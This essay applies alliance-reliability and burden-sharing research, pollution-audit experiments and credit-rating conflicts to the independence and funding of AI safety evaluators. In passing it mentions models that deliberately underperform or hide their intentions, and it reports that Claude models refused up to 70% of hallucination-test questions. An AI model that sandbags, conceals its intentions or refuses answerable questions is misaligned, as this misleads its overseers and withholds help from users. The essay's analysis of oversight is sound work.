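Studies from the 1980s found that allies joined their partners in war only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell argued in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) that this figure was too pessimistic, because many of those allies had never promised to fight in those wars. Some had promised only to consult or to stay neutral. Others had promised to fight only against a particular enemy or in a particular region. For example, the United States limited its promise under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to communist aggression, so the promise did not cover Pakistan's 1971 war with India.

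Leeds and colleagues listed the wars, found the treaties whose conditions each war had met, and compared what each ally did with what it had promised. A defence promise counted as kept if the ally fought on its partner's side, and a neutrality promise counted as kept if the ally stayed out. By this measure, allies kept their promises 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1945.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found that allies fulfilled their commitments 50% of the time. In the most recent count, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) estimate that allies fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two hundred years, and a smaller share after the Second World War.

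| Count | Wars up to | Promises counted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies from the 1980s | 1965 | Any alliance, kept if the ally joined the war | About 25% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1945 | Specific promises whose conditions the war met | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 2003 | Specific promises, as above | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 2003 | Defence alliances only | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 2003, from 1945 only | Defence alliances only | 14% |
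| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years of wars | Updated data and coding rules | About two thirds |

Part of the spread comes from which kinds of promise are counted. Staying out of a war is easier than joining one, so counts that include promises of restraint should give higher rates. But the biggest difference is over time. Storm's figures imply that allies kept 36 of 59 defence promises (61%) before 1945 and 6 of 43 (14%) afterwards.

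The later figure looks worse than it is, partly because Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted an ally as taking part in a war only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or suffered at least 100 battle deaths. Their dataset therefore records the United States as breaking its promise to Taiwan in 1958, when mainland China fired more than 470,000 artillery rounds at the Quemoy islands in six weeks. Yet the United States sent Taiwan howitzers, supplied air-to-air missiles that helped it win the air battles, and escorted its supply convoys. China stopped the attack on condition that the escorts end.

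With only 43 cases, single coding decisions also matter. New Zealand's alliance with Australia and the United States was coded as broken because New Zealand appeared to have stayed out of the Korean War, but Storm notes that newer data show it taking part. Correcting that entry raises the share of promises kept from 14% to 16%. Chiba and colleagues attribute the low figure for multilateral alliances to a few closely related cases, and may partly mean the Arab League, which accounts for seven of the broken promises. Leaving out the Arab League raises the original figure only to 17%.

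Reiter looks at the same decades and finds no clear violation of any alliance treaty, once he allows for the flexible wording. Both findings can be true, because a country that promised only to "act" can send missiles and stay within its treaty, while its partner may still be left to fight alone. None of these studies quite measures the share of partners who got the help they needed, which is more useful to a client than the share of promises that were technically kept.

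### Doubtful alliances get tested more

All these counts include only alliances that faced a war, and better coding won't fix that. Attackers have reason to choose countries whose allies they expect to stay at home, and an alliance that deters every attack is never counted. Only 19% of the defence alliances active after 1945 were tested by Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's standard, compared with 53% in the earlier period. NATO is missing from the counts because it invoked its mutual defence clause only after the attacks of September 2001, which were not a war between states.

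A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 80 out of 100 alliances are solid and would keep their promises 90% of the time, while the other 20 are doubtful and would keep them 30% of the time. If every alliance faced a war, allies would keep 78% of their promises. But if attackers test only 4 of the solid alliances and 8 of the doubtful ones, allies will on average keep 3.6 promises in the first group and 2.4 in the second. That is 6 out of 12, so a researcher would report a rate of 50%.

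The selection bias may be smaller than it seems. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* found that less reliable alliances were worse at deterring disputes, as the selection argument predicts, but also that their disputes were less likely to escalate. A country that doubts its ally may concede before fighting starts, so some doubtful alliances are missing from the count too. However, a country that had to surrender territory for lack of help would probably not consider its ally reliable.

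### When relying is worth the risk

A client does not need a perfect provider. It should rely on one if

price + (chance of need × chance of default × loss) < cost of own provision,

where default means that the provider fails to perform when the client needs it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the client will need defending, it will lose 1,000 if nobody comes, the provider charges 5, and doing the job itself would cost 40. With a 25% chance of default, reliance costs 5 + 0.1 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 30, which is less than 40. With a 50% chance of default it costs 55, and the client should defend itself. The default rate of one third that Chiba and colleagues estimate gives about 38, only just in favour of relying. The balance tips at 35%.

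The two older studies support opposite decisions in this example, so the disputes over coding matter. The rule also assumes that the client's own defence always works. If it would fail one time in ten, the true cost of self-provision is 50, and relying on the provider remains worthwhile up to a default rate of 45%.

The client should not put the average default rate into the formula, because default is more likely where need is more likely. In the made-up example above, a member of a solid alliance has a 5% chance of attack and a 10% chance of default, so relying on the alliance costs it 10. A member of a doubtful alliance has a 40% chance of attack and a 70% chance of default, so relying costs it 285. The pooled figures, a 12% chance of attack and a 50% default rate among the alliances attacked, give a cost of 65. Anyone who used them would advise all 100 to defend themselves, which would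 be bad advice for the 80 in solid alliances.

Narang and LeVeck, in *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019), argue that countries can also reduce the danger of abandonment by diversifying their alliances. If two providers each default half the time, independently of each other, both default a quarter of the time. In the original example, relying on both would cost 10 in payments plus 25 in expected losses, or 35 in total, so it would be worth relying on two providers but not on one. The saving is smaller if the providers tend to default together, as two allies who fear the same enemy might.

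### Withdrawing a service to gain leverage

A provider may also stop its service to put pressure on a client that depends on it. In early March 2025, a few days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued publicly at the White House, the United States paused its intelligence sharing with Ukraine, as CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed. It also suspended Ukraine's access to a government programme that supplied commercial satellite images from Maxar. On 11 March, after talks in Jeddah, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed to resume intelligence sharing immediately.

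The timing strongly suggests that the United States stopped the service to put pressure on Ukraine. The service had not suddenly become too expensive to provide. The United States did not break an alliance, because it had no defence treaty with Ukraine, but the case resembles the hold-up problem from the previous section. A client that uses the decision rule should therefore not treat the chance of default as fixed, because it may rise as the client becomes more dependent.

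American allies in general have since planned for less American protection without giving it up. UDLAP's *In Search of Plan B*, a university summary of a 2026 essay by Philip Gordon and Mara Karlin, describes these preparations as prudence and reports that allies still prefer the United States to stay engaged. An article in The Strategist, *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order*, likewise finds that core allies are hedging less widely than many predicted. The decision rule may explain why. Doubt about the provider raises the expected cost of reliance, but replacing American satellites and intelligence with their own would also cost European countries a great deal and take years.

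### From allies to safety providers

Someone who wanted to apply the alliance record to AI evaluators and monitors might argue as follows:

1. An ally has to keep its promise when doing so is most expensive, and it will then reconsider its own interests.
2. A safety provider is in the same position.
3. When war came, allies broke somewhere between a quarter and a half of their promises, or more by some counts.
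4. A client has no better hold over a safety provider than a country has over its ally.
5. A client should therefore expect a safety provider to default about as often as allies do.

The comparison between allies and outside providers is fair, although providers have less at stake. Suppose an evaluator has promised to test a developer's model within two weeks, for $200,000 on delivery. Two other developers then bring their releases forward, and doing the test on time would now cost the evaluator $300,000 in overtime and lost work. The evaluator would be tempted to back out unless backing out would cost it more than $100,000. An evaluator can also face a form of entrapment if a developer announces a release date and names the evaluator before the tests are finished. The evaluator must then choose between rushing the work and taking the blame for a delay.

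The default rates carry over less well. Attackers look for countries with doubtful allies, which raises the rate of default, but dangerous flaws in a model are not more common when its evaluator is weak. For accidents, the alliance figures may therefore overstate the risk of default. They are a better guide to monitoring, because criminals can look for the system with the worst monitor. However, everybody notices when an army fails to arrive, while an evaluator that runs half the tests it promised can still deliver a report on time, so counts of visible defaults would miss much of what goes wrong.

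The inference fails most clearly in claiming that a client has no better hold over its provider than a country has over its ally. No world court can make a country go to war for its ally, whereas a developer can sue an evaluator for breach of contract. The two sides can therefore deliberately bind the provider with a penalty, such as the $150,000 for late delivery in the example above. But a court can only award money months later, and it cannot produce a test result when the client needs one. A provider may also insist on the kind of wording Reiter found in treaties. An evaluator that has promised only "reasonable efforts" can deliver very little without clearly breaking its contract, so the client should ask for dates, named staff and a minimum amount of testing.

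In principle, a developer can also change providers more easily than a country can change allies. But the Frontier Model Forum has observed that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, so the developer's choice may be limited. A second evaluator would also need access to the model, and probably time to learn the developer's systems, before it could take over. A developer that wants this option has to prepare the second evaluator in advance, perhaps by giving it a small part of every test.

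Commercial providers can also fail a client without anyone breaking a promise. A company can go bankrupt, a competitor of the client can buy it, or a government can bar it from serving the client, as happened with Maxar's images. If the chance of such an event is 5% a year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A client that could never find a replacement would face that whole risk. A client that needs a year to replace a provider would be without one at the end of the five years only if it had lost its provider in the past year, a chance of 5%. If it needs only three months, the chance is just over 1%.

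## Burden-sharing: who pays when protection is shared

In the arrangements described so far, each client pays its provider. Allies rarely charge each other for protection. Each raises its own forces, which protect all of them, and has to decide how much to contribute. AI developers are in a similar position when one works out a better way to test models and the others read about it.

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treated an alliance's protection as a public good, which means that it is hard to exclude any member and that protecting one member leaves no less protection for the rest. They concluded that if every member considers only its own interests, the alliance will buy too little protection, and its largest member will pay a share of the cost that exceeds its share of the benefits.

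### Two countries and one defence

Suppose a large country values total protection G at 10·ln(G), a small country values it at 2·ln(G), and each unit costs either country 1. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. One more unit is worth 10/G to the large country and 2/G to the small one. On its own, the large country would buy protection until 10/G equals 1, at G = 10, and the small one would stop at G = 2.

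Once they are allies, each country benefits from the other's forces. When the large country supplies 10 units, another unit is worth only 0.2 to the small country, so it buys none. The small country gets five times the protection it would have bought alone and pays nothing. But one more unit is worth 12/G to the two countries together, so the efficient total is 12. The large country stops at 10 because it ignores the benefit to its ally. The large country receives 10/12 of the benefit (about 83%) and pays the whole cost.

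In this example, the shortage only reduces the two countries' combined net benefit from 17.8 to 17.6. The shortage is much worse when no member is large. Six countries that each value protection at 2·ln(G) would also need a total of 12, but none of them wants to add anything once the total reaches 2. Their combined net benefit is then 6.3 instead of 17.8. An alliance with one dominant member may therefore get roughly enough protection but argue about who pays, while a group of equals can end up badly defended.

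The large country can't easily threaten to stop paying because, as Olson and Zeckhauser point out, it values the protection most and so would lose most by withholding it. A better solution is to share the cost of each additional unit in proportion to the benefits. If the large country pays ten twelfths of the cost of the two missing units, it pays 1.67 for protection worth 1.82 to it, and the small country pays 0.33 for protection worth 0.36. Both gain, and both want to stop at 12 units.

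NATO members have each paid a negotiated percentage of the cost of the alliance's common depots and pipelines. In 1960, smaller members tended to spend a larger share of their income on these facilities than larger members did, whereas larger members tended to spend the larger share on their main forces. Cost-sharing was probably not the only reason for this difference, because the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries.

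### Forces that also serve their owner

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on fourteen NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, the smallest economy, spent 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the percentage it spent was 0.49, where 1 means a perfect match. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy but spending of 7.7%, more than any member except the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged that such national purposes would make free-riding less common.

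The economist Todd Sandler and his co-authors developed this point into the joint-product model, in which defence spending produces several kinds of benefit. *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) gives examples. A nuclear arsenal can deter attacks on every ally. An army protects allies too, but soldiers guarding one stretch of border cannot guard another. British operations against terrorism in Northern Ireland mostly benefited Britain alone. The larger the share of defence benefits that an ally can get only from its own forces, the less it can leave to others.

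In the two-country example, suppose that the small country's own forces also patrol its coast. If it supplies g units, the patrols are worth an extra 1.6·ln(g) to it and nothing to its ally. When total protection is 10, another unit is worth 0.2 + 1.6/g to the small country. This equals the cost of 1 at g = 2, so the small country now supplies 2 and the large one cuts back to 8. The cost is split more fairly, but total protection is still 10 because the large country still stops adding units once the total reaches 10. For the total to rise, the large country would need private benefits of its own.

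Sandler and Murdoch use the joint-product model to explain why NATO's burdens have shifted. Until 1966, the alliance relied mainly on the threat of nuclear retaliation, which protected every ally. In 1967 it adopted flexible response, a doctrine that required conventional and nuclear forces to work together. A country that neglected its army could now become the weak point that invited an attack. For the 1990s, Sandler and Murdoch found no evidence that large allies were bearing a disproportionate share of the burden for small ones, but they predicted that this imbalance would return. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found the first sign of it in 2010, and Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, found clear evidence for 2011 to 2017.

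That is a fairly good forecast, but all these correlations share a weakness. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-Riding in Alliances*, object that the United States has military interests all over the world and would spend more than Denmark even if NATO did not exist. They looked instead at how twelve smaller allies changed their spending between 1956 and 1988 when the superpowers changed theirs. They added each ally's response to American growth to its response to Soviet growth in years when the Soviet budget grew faster, and called the ally a free-rider if the sum was less than one.

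By this test, nearly all of the smaller allies were free-riders, with Portugal the only clear exception, but the smallest free-rode no more than the rest. Distance from the Soviet bloc seemed to matter more than size. Norway, which bordered the Soviet Union, had a combined response of about 0.5, while Britain's was about −0.4, although its economy was far larger. The test supports the main claim of the 1966 theory but not its claim about size.

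### NATO's 5% target

At a summit in The Hague in 2025, NATO members agreed to raise their spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. Of this, 3.5% is for core defence such as troops and weapons, and 1.5% is for related investments such as cybersecurity (Internazionale, *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP*, 2026). The estimates below of core defence spending in 2026 come from ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), an Estonian research centre's summary of NATO data, except for the American figure, which comes from The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026).

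| Member | Core defence, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Lithuania | 5.33 |
| Estonia | 5.11 |
| Latvia | 4.92 |
| Poland | 4.68 |
| Greece | 3.65 |
| United States | About 3.2 |
| European allies and Canada together | 2.53 |
| Slovenia | 1.61 |

The joint-product model fits Lithuania's defence spending better than the pure public good model, since Lithuanian troops defend Lithuania first. If protection were a pure public good, Lithuania would spend very little, because its contribution hardly changes NATO's total. Krüger and Neugart (2026), in *Contributing to the global public good*, compared each NATO member's spending after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 with that of a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it. Members that bordered Russia or Ukraine raised their spending by more than their comparison countries did. The other members did not cut theirs, although they would have if they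 were simply free-riding on their neighbours' efforts.

The United States still spends more than all the other members combined, about $850 billion compared with $634 billion. But the others' share of the total has risen from 30.3% in 2021 to 42.7%. It is hard to say how much of this rise is due to fear of Russia, American pressure or doubt about whether the United States would help. Such doubt gives a country more reason to buy its own protection, because it can count on less from its ally.

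The 5% pledge does not change the incentives Olson and Zeckhauser identified. A country that spends another billion still bears the whole cost, while its allies share the benefit. Spain opposes the target, and the defence-data firm Janes forecasts that members other than the United States will average only 2.5% of GDP by 2030. Self-reported figures also need checking. NATO said in its annual report for 2025 that every ally had reported meeting the old 2% target, but revised data put Czechia, Slovenia and Albania below it.

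### Dividing the work by type

Allies can also specialise, so that each supplies one capability for everyone. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighter jets, and other NATO members have taken turns patrolling their airspace since 2004.

Suppose two allies each need a radar network and a fleet of minesweepers. Each capability costs 30 to set up, plus 10 for every country it covers. If each country builds its own radar and minesweepers, each pays 80. If one runs the radar for both and the other clears mines for both, each pays 50.

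Each country saves 30, the set-up cost of the capability it gives up. To regain the capability, it would have to pay that cost and wait for new crews to train. If having no minesweepers in a war would cost a country 1,000, specialising is worthwhile only if the chance of needing them and not getting them is below 3%.

Specialisation makes free-riding harder, though. In the 1966 theory, one ally's forces can stand in for another's, so a small ally can cut its contribution without much effect. If an ally supplies the alliance's only minesweepers, the others will notice when it withholds them. Specialised allies can also answer a threat to withdraw with a threat of their own, although this works badly if one supplies radar, which is needed every day, and the other supplies minesweepers, which are needed only in a war.

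AI evaluators have also specialised, some in biology and others in cyberattacks or scheming. A developer that relied fully on one evaluator in each area would save the cost of three teams, but it would have to rebuild all three functions if the evaluators left. It would also have less bargaining power than an ally, because the evaluators do not depend on it for their own safety and it could withhold only money and access.

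### What AI developers share

The theory of alliances applies to some parts of AI safety testing much better than to others.

| Result of the work | Who can use it | What discourages sharing |
|---|---|---|
| A testing method | Any developer or evaluator | It may help attackers or rivals |
| A set of test questions | Anyone who has a copy | Models may learn the answers if it leaks |
| A finding about an incident | Developers with similar systems | Embarrassment and legal risk |
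| A test of one company's model | Mainly that company, and the public if published | Commercial secrets |

Suppose a developer spends $2 million on a way to catch models that deliberately underperform. Once it publishes the method, its rivals can use it for a fraction of the cost. No single AI developer dominates the field as the United States dominated NATO in 1964, so the example with six equal countries is probably the better guide. It suggests that developers will produce too few shared methods and no large developer will make up most of the shortfall. Private benefits reduce the problem somewhat, because a company that publishes good safety research may find it easier to hire researchers and will understand the method better than anyone who only reads about it.

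Developers cannot free-ride on tests of each other's models. OpenAI, for example, learns little about its own model from a test of Anthropic's. Each company has to pay for its own tests if it wants to know whether its model is safe to release. It will still have too little reason to consider harm to the public. Sharing costs among developers would not correct this, because the public has no part in their decision.

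### Trading tests, pooling money and paying through taxes

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's released models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could test its models more directly. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with harmful requests. In tests of whether models make up facts, OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more mistakes.

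This was more like a trade than an alliance. Each company got a competitor's opinion of its own models, and that opinion was of little direct use to other developers. Olson and Zeckhauser remark that exchanging private goods is as useful between enemies as between allies, which may be why two fierce rivals could manage it. Either company could also stop if the other did careless work. The shared benefit came from the methods and results they published.

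Neither company relied on the other, since the models were already on sale and each company had done its own tests before release. The arrangement would also be hard to extend. Six developers that all tested each other would need 30 tests, whereas a joint body could test them all with six. And two companies that expect to trade again might go easy on each other.

Developers can instead pool their money. The Frontier Model Forum does shared work for its members, and in 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists created the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for independent research. In theory, pooling can help a great deal. If the six equal countries in the earlier example split the cost of every unit equally, each wants to buy until its benefit from another unit, 2/G, equals its share of the cost, 1/6. The total is then 12, the efficient amount, instead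 of 2.

Developers have less reason to join a pool if they can stay out and still read whatever it publishes. A joint body could encourage companies to join by reserving some results for members, such as unpublished test questions, but this would leave the models of companies that don't join less well tested.

Governments can pay for shared work out of taxes, and they have more reason than developers to care about harm to the public. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became UK AISI. The institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so developers and evaluators in any country can use it. Other governments can then free-ride by using British tools without paying for them.

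Britain paid for its own institute although it is far from the largest economy. It probably did so partly for benefits that it could not get from another country's institute, such as staff who can advise its ministers and early access to models. Its reasons may be similar to Lithuania's for keeping a large army.

### Whether outside testing replaces the developer's own

If an outside evaluator supplies part of the assurance a developer wants, the developer may cut its own testing. Economists call this crowding out. In the two-country example, crowding out is complete. If someone else supplied 4 units of protection, the large country would cut its own supply from 10 to 6, and the total would not change.

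Defence budgets offer some evidence on how large the effect is in practice. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, estimated how 27 allies responded to each other's spending up to 2021. When all of a country's allies permanently raised their spending by 1%, the country cut its own by about 0.02% in the short run and by 0.21% to 0.31% over fifteen years. For a country whose allies together spend ten times as much as it does, the fifteen-year cut amounts to two or three cents for every extra dollar its allies spend, compared with the whole dollar that the simple example predicts.

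These figures suggest that crowding out happens slowly and, at least among countries that maintain their own armies, is far from complete. Someone who checked a developer's safety team a year after an outside evaluator arrived might see no change and wrongly conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

A company can shrink a team much faster than a country can shrink an army, so the effect may differ in size between the two. The Frontier Model Forum's statement that outside assessments do not replace internal work is evidence of what developers intend. To find out what they actually do, researchers would need each developer's testing hours and staff numbers over several years, both for risks that outsiders test and for risks they don't. Even then, the comparison could hide any crowding out if developers invite outsiders mainly where a risk is growing, because they may be expanding their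 own testing there too.

A developer will probably cut more of its own safety work if outside work can replace it. NATO allies had less reason to free-ride once their forces had to work together. Similarly, a developer has more reason to keep its biologists if the evaluator needs them to explain the developer's results and challenge the evaluator's. The evaluator could also refuse to begin until the developer has finished its own test and filed the results with a third party, so the developer would have to keep a team that can run the test.

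## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Unless an evaluator can afford to lose the job, it can't insist that a developer finish its own tests first. A nonprofit that gets half its income from one developer probably can't afford to lose that developer's work. The more an evaluator depends on the company it tests, the less free it is to refuse work or publish bad results.

To be independent, an evaluator should not be owned or governed by the developer, and it should not hold shares that would lose value if its report were unfavourable. Its independence also depends on whether its income comes from the developer, especially if that income varies with what it finds, and on who picks the evaluator and who can replace it. Other business between the two companies matters too. A firm that tests a model for a fee, and earns ten times as much installing the same model for its customers, has a reason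 to report favourably on it. Finally, an evaluator may fear retaliation, such as a lawsuit or the loss of access to the next model.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can distort the result even when every candidate is honest and unpaid. Suppose ten reviewers assess a model's risks and disagree only because the evidence is ambiguous. If the developer knows which reviewer is the most lenient and picks that one, the verdict will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations more favourable than a typical reviewer's, which is the expected maximum of ten draws from a normal distribution. With only two reviewers to choose from, the bias is still nearly 0.6 standard deviations.

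### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the evaluator comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and take measurements.

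The system already had safeguards. The regulator certified auditors and could decertify any who filed false reports. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

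The experiment covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
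- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particles in the air, and 73% had readings just below it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed the plant was within the limit. The new rules cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

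Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The new rules therefore changed how auditors behaved and did not just attract better auditors.

Actual pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The way the regulator applied penalties probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit. Truthful reports changed behaviour where plants expected someone to act on them. An AI evaluator's report will probably also have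 little effect if nobody is prepared to delay a release because of it.

The new rules changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show which changes mattered. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, and an example with invented numbers shows why.

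Suppose an auditor finds a violation at a plant. Reporting it would cost the auditor 50 in expected future business from the plant, and the plant would pay a bribe of 60 for a clean report. Being exposed for lying would cost the auditor 400. Without back-checks, the chance of exposure is 5%, so the expected cost of lying is 20. Random assignment removes the fear of losing business, but the auditor still gains 60 by lying, against an expected cost of 20. Back-checks that raise the chance of exposure to 20% raise the expected cost to 80, but an auditor who also depends on the plant for work gains 110 by lying. Lying costs the auditor more than it brings in only when both reforms are in place, with an expected cost of 80 against a gain of 60.

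The design would be harder to use for AI. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading ten days later with the same instrument. A second evaluator can similarly rerun a set of test questions, but will struggle to repeat a judgement about whether a model is hiding its intentions. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. They estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit, very tentatively, at $7,300.

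### Finding someone who will sign

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. A Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had certified the dam as stable the year before for its owner, the mining company Vale. TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09, meaning the dam's strength exceeded the load on it by 9%, while engineers commonly want a margin of about 30%. One of the TÜV SÜD engineers had warned colleagues by email that the dam would probably not pass and that Vale would press them to sign anyway.

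Brazilian prosecutors say that Vale had replaced another firm, Tractebel, after it declined to certify the dam. They allege that TÜV SÜD stood to lose other work from Vale. In 2020 they charged employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse.

If the prosecutors are right, Tractebel behaved as an evaluator should, but its refusal made no difference because Vale could hire someone else. The refusal would have been much more useful if the regulator had heard about it immediately. AI developers could easily guard against this by publishing the name of every evaluator that has declined an assessment, withdrawn from one or been dismissed.

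Credit ratings raise the same problem on a larger scale, because the companies and banks that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues describe two studies of the effect. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

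Credit rating agencies argue in their defence that nobody would pay for a rating that investors did not believe. If an agency has a thousand clients who all pay the same amount, inflating one client's rating protects a thousandth of its income and puts the rest at risk. This argument is reasonable for ordinary company bonds but weaker for mortgage securities, because a small number of banks brought the agencies much of that business before 2008. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Some of those ratings were honest errors about house prices, so the figure does not measure corruption.

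Duflo and colleagues accept that a credit rating agency in a concentrated market has more reason to protect its reputation, but they conclude from recent American history that this is not enough without oversight. AI evaluators are in a worse position than rating agencies were with company bonds, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. An evaluator that earns its income equally from five developers loses a fifth of it if it offends one.

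In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay them up front. An agency paid in advance has less reason to worry that the client will dislike the rating, but it still has reason to worry about losing the client's future business.

### Who funds AI evaluators

System cards are the reports that developers publish with new models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Developers carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 by outsiders, or just over two per card. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly across developers, and in some cases a developer had funded an evaluator that helped assess its models. Much of the money came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and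 government sources, a concentration significantly greater than chance would produce.

The 68% does not measure share of effort or of influence on the decision to release, because a short quiz and a three-month study each count as one evaluation. The counts also omit any evaluation that no system card cites. The mapping depends on what evaluators and funders disclose, and undisclosed money could make the true network more or less concentrated.

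Relying on shared funders creates a different risk from relying on developers' fees. A developer wants a clean report, but a foundation that gives money because it fears AI may prefer evaluators who share its fears. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes this kind of complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. He traces much of their funding to effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI, and notes that the same names recur on their boards. One METR board member, for example, was a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman thinks predictions that AI will destroy humanity are crank claims, so he isn't neutral either. Still, readers should count matching conclusions from two evaluators with the same funder and overlapping boards as somewhat less than two independent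 opinions.

Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A rule that excluded everyone who had ever worked at an AI company would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems.

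### The Evaluator Forum's terms

On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than a hundred people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of several evaluators that might get the work. They want embedded evaluators that are not owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have no other significant commercial business with them, and accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. They also want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The signatories ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that is secure even after an unflattering report. Other terms cover access and publication.

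The letter leaves the choice of evaluator to the developer and does not forbid paying a flat fee. A developer could therefore keep picking the most lenient of ten honest reviewers and still meet every condition on ownership, business and pay. However, the signatories ask developers to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree. That would help, because three lenient reviewers are harder to find than one.

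On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work.

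Anthropic and Accenture already had a large commercial relationship. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

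| Term in the letter | Accenture at Anthropic | METR |
|---|---|---|
| No ownership or governance by a developer | Met | Met |
| No other significant business with the developer | Not met | Met, though METR gets free access and computing |
| No payment that depends on findings | Anthropic pays; a flat fee would be allowed | Takes no payment |
| Funding that would survive a bad report | Large income from other clients | Donations |

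Anthropic's own definition of independence is easier for Accenture to satisfy. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Anthropic could not silence a firm that size by withdrawing its money, although the loss might affect Faculty more, since it is much smaller than Accenture, its parent.

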